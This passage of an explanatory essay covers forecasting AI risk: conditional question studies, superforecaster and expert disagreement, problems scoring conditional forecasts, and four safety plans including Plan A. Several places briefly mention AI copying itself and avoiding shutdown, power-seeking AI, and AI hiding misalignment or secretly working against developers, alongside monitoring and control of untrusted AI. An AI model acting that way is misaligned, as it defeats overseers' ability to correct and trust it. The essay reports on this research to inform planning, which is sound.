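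A separate team turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative to the superforecasters than any of the popular questions. Among questions about 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, although that difference could be due to chance. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models provided almost no information.

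Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, and they often disagreed with the superforecasters about which ones mattered:

| Question | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will there still be no AGI by 2070 that passes tests of alignment? | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Will developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050? | 1.6% | 3.0% |
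| Will AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030? | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The second row is a timeline question, which ranked third out of 13 for the experts and second to last for the superforecasters. The experts would learn quite a lot about the danger if machines matched human intelligence, but the superforecasters would still want evidence that AI had harmed someone.

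These rankings are fragile. Each expert answered only three or six questions, so one strong opinion could move a question far up or down the ranking. As a check, the researchers included a question chosen at random from those that had scored badly in the first round. The experts ranked this question, about AI making purchases by itself, second among those about 2030. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of attitude.

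Many superforecasters also struggled to give consistent answers. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of a warning sign at 20%, and the chance of extinction if the sign appears at 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the chance of the sign followed by extinction is already 2%. The survey software caught errors like this and prompted people to revise their answers.

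Anyone can now answer some of the questions on Metaculus. *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question, four of the most informative signs, and a conditional pair for each sign. The series runs until 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested whether such questions could settle a real disagreement. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project.

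The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants debated it on a forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

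The median forecasts hardly moved, with the sceptics' going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything they had heard from the sceptics.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all of them resolving by 2030. The most promising was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. For a typical pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, the forecasts of catastrophe were:

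| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using 22% as a compromise probability, their expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement. The gap would shrink only if the finding did not occur. The finding itself would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react.

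A sceptic's low starting forecast limits how much they can expect any question to change it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because their average future forecast would then be higher than their present one.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

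They didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive this century either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were also fairly close on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster, which a forecast of AGI's arrival doesn't cover.

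The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, expected society to respond to early harms, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

Several popular indicators were uninformative for the median person in either group, such as whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before deploying it. The concerned group gave a median probability of 10% that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. AI has since done this on any ordinary reading, but by the groups' own conditional forecasts, this result should have made the concerned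 group slightly less worried and hardly affected the sceptics.

Each group would learn the most from seeing people on its own side change their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question about 2030 was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Members of both groups may be deferring to their friends, but they may also assume that people they trust would change their minds only in response to important new evidence.

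In *Roots of Disagreement*, everyone answered the same list of questions, but two people may divide the future into different scenarios. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in your own probabilities, since it's easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one.

### Forecasts that nobody will ever score

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met, so asking about several conditions at once wastes a lot of effort. In the trial of conditional trees, superforecasters considered four warning signs and estimated the chance of extinction under each of the 16 combinations of signs appearing or not appearing. Only one combination can occur, so nobody can ever check the other 15 estimates.

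Unlikely conditions have the same problem. If a tournament has 20 questions, each with an independent condition that is 5% likely, on average one question can be scored, and there is a 36% chance that none can. Forecasters who know this have little reason to work hard on the unlikely scenarios, even if those are the ones planners most need to understand.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve from 2030 onwards, whether forecasters update the way they said they would. This check doesn't require waiting until 2100. It would show whether people can predict their own reactions, which is useful for finding cruxes, but someone could update exactly as they predicted and still be wrong about AI.

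### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show a cause

Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of what a policy would do. If the US government passes AI regulations by 2030, the regulations might reduce the risk, but the government may have passed them because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore be more worried in worlds with the regulations and still think they help.

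A treaty to slow AI could make a timeline forecast misleading in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is technically close and a 50% chance that it is distant, and that governments are more likely to sign a treaty if it is close:

| | AGI is close | AGI is distant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| AGI by 2035 without a treaty | 90% | 20% |
| AGI by 2035 with a treaty | 60% | 10% |

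The treaty makes AGI by 2035 less likely in both columns. But most treaties are signed in the first column, so the chance of AGI by 2035 given a treaty is

(0.5 × 0.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10%) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 53%,

while without a treaty it is only 42%. A minister who saw just these two figures might conclude that treaties speed up AI.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by including more of the background in the condition. For example, they can compare two worlds where AI had reached the same level by 2028, one with a treaty and one without. The difference between the two forecasts will then be closer to the treaty's effect. But each extra detail makes the condition less likely to come true, which makes it less likely that anyone will score the forecast.

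### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing at maximum technical speed, because it considers this more informative than guessing how much governments would slow AI down.

Such a forecast gives governments a date by which they need to be ready to intervene, and a baseline for judging whether a proposed limit on computing power would delay AI progress much. People can also combine it with their own views about politics. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 on this assumption. Someone who accepts that figure, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a slowdown would delay an Automated Coder that would otherwise have arrived by then until after that date, should put the overall chance at 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If the group had published only its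 overall forecast, readers who disagreed about politics couldn't have separated the forecast without a slowdown from the group's view of how likely a slowdown was to cause a delay.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because nobody can observe how fast AI could have progressed. Companies might delay a model for extra safety tests, or governments might restrict chip exports, and people might never agree on whether the delay or restriction broke the forecast's condition.

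The larger problem is that these arguments would mostly start after a miss. If the Automated Coder arrives by 2030, the forecast will count as a success, but if it doesn't, the forecast's defenders can blame a slowdown and ask for an annulment. Suppose forecasters believe the chance of arrival by 2030 is 60% and expect judges to accept this excuse half the time. They then expect to be scored in all of the 60% of cases where it arrives, but in only half of the 40% where it doesn't, so the best probability to report is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. If judges always accept the excuse, the best report is 100%.

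Forecasters could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a law capping the computing power used for training AI, and letting someone else decide whether one had happened. They could also publish an unconditional forecast, which would be scored whatever governments did.

### Four plans and their conditions

A plan can also assume a condition, which doesn't have to be the most likely one but must be definite enough for planners to work out what to do.

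In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive in a world much like today's. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, sketched a plan for short timelines in *What's the short timeline plan?* That April, Google DeepMind published a safety approach that it wanted to be able to use at any time. In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an agreed slowdown.

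| Plan | Condition | Research it favours | What people give up | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearcasting | Transformative AI arrives in a world like today's, for example soon and by current methods | Supervising and testing models similar to current ones | Preparation for new designs and different politics | The world no longer resembles the one assumed |
| Hobbhahn's plan | By 2027, AI can replace a top researcher at a leading company | Security, monitoring and ways to use untrusted AI safely | Slow basic research and most work on government | The date passes, or governments step in |
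| Google DeepMind's approach | AGI could come at any time, by roughly current methods and without sudden jumps | Safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing systems | Research that needs a new way of building AI | Tests find a dangerous ability, or AI improves in an unexpected way |
| Plan A | The US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify | Verification technology and about a decade of work on alignment | Speed, secrecy and the leaders' advantage | The deal collapses, or alignment remains unsolved |

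Funders had to make decisions about transformative AI when it might be decades away. They could hardly judge how dangerous misaligned AI would be without knowing who would build it or how. To deal with this problem, Karnofsky later imagined a company that expected to develop transformative AI within a year, using the methods of the time, and had between six months and two years before a rival could do the same. He could then ask what the company should test and when it should deploy its AI.

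People can use a nearcast to make a plan concrete without believing that AI will come soon. Nobody can score a nearcast, though, and one reader objected to the name because "nowcasting" in fields such as weather has a track record and regular feedback, while nearcasting has neither. Nearcasts also need regular revision, since one from 2022 describes a world in which ChatGPT didn't exist and few politicians were talking about AI risk.

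Hobbhahn thought it plausible that AI could replace top researchers by 2027, and was concerned that so few detailed plans for this were public. At minimum, Hobbhahn's plan aimed to keep the models from being stolen and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against its developers. With about two years available, the plan relied on methods that already existed in some form rather than on a scientific breakthrough.

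A reply pointed out that the post also assumed governments wouldn't react in time. This may be a cautious assumption for a company deciding how to protect itself, but it is a poor guide for the whole field. If everyone follows a plan that takes government inaction for granted, nobody will work on getting governments to act. The latest forecasts from the *AI 2027* team make Hobbhahn's deadline look more realistic than it did to many people in early 2025.

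Google DeepMind was very uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so instead of choosing a date, it concentrated on safeguards that developers could put in place quickly. Some of these train the model to behave well and help people supervise it. Others, such as monitoring and access limits, are backups in case the training fails. The company also tests its models for dangerous abilities, which gives it a clearer trigger for action than a date would.

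This approach is still conditional on how AI develops. If abilities grow fairly smoothly, developers can find problems in weaker models and fix them before stronger ones arrive. A sudden jump would remove that opportunity, whether it came next year or in 2040. Being ready at any time includes being ready now, so in practice the approach resembles a plan for short timelines.

### A plan that has to create its own condition

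The first three plans are responses to events, but Plan A's supporters have to bring about the condition themselves, and they don't think it likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

The agreement would have four principles. Countries would avoid a runaway period in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI companies would publish their research, including how they train their models. Other companies and countries would be able to catch up, so that no small group controlled all the most powerful AI. Finally, the arrangement would be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and a new race would be much faster, so the parties would destroy the data centres built since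 then.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that the system would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

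Change would still be fast during the slowdown, though slower than in the alternative. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there while researchers, with help from AI, worked on alignment. The economy would grow by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

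Kokotajlo argues that a few months would almost certainly not be enough. An AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on testing to find every failure. They might also have to stop and repeat parts of the work several times as methods changed. He thinks even a decade might be too short if only humans did the research, but that large numbers of trustworthy expert-level AIs might finish it in a few years.

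Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on us. Crediting Plan A with the whole difference would repeat the minister's mistake about the treaty. Governments that could agree on Plan A would probably handle AI better than average without it, so some of the improvement would be due to the governments rather than the plan. The two estimates also refer to slightly different outcomes.

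The timing is awkward too. In the interview, the decision to seek a deal falls to a US president in 2028 or 2029. That fit Kokotajlo's July 2026 forecast, which had a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. It fits less well with what the authors expected in November, that AI would surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, a president who waits until 2029 will be negotiating after the dangerous period has begun. If a deal comes in time, their forecast will no longer apply, because it assumed no slowdown.

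Kokotajlo's more immediate proposals don't need China's agreement. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Because Chinese companies build heavily on American progress, he expects slowing the US to slow China too.

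He also wants engineers to start developing the verification equipment now. Governments can't sign a verifiable deal until someone has built the means to verify it, so this work has to begin while the deal still looks unlikely.
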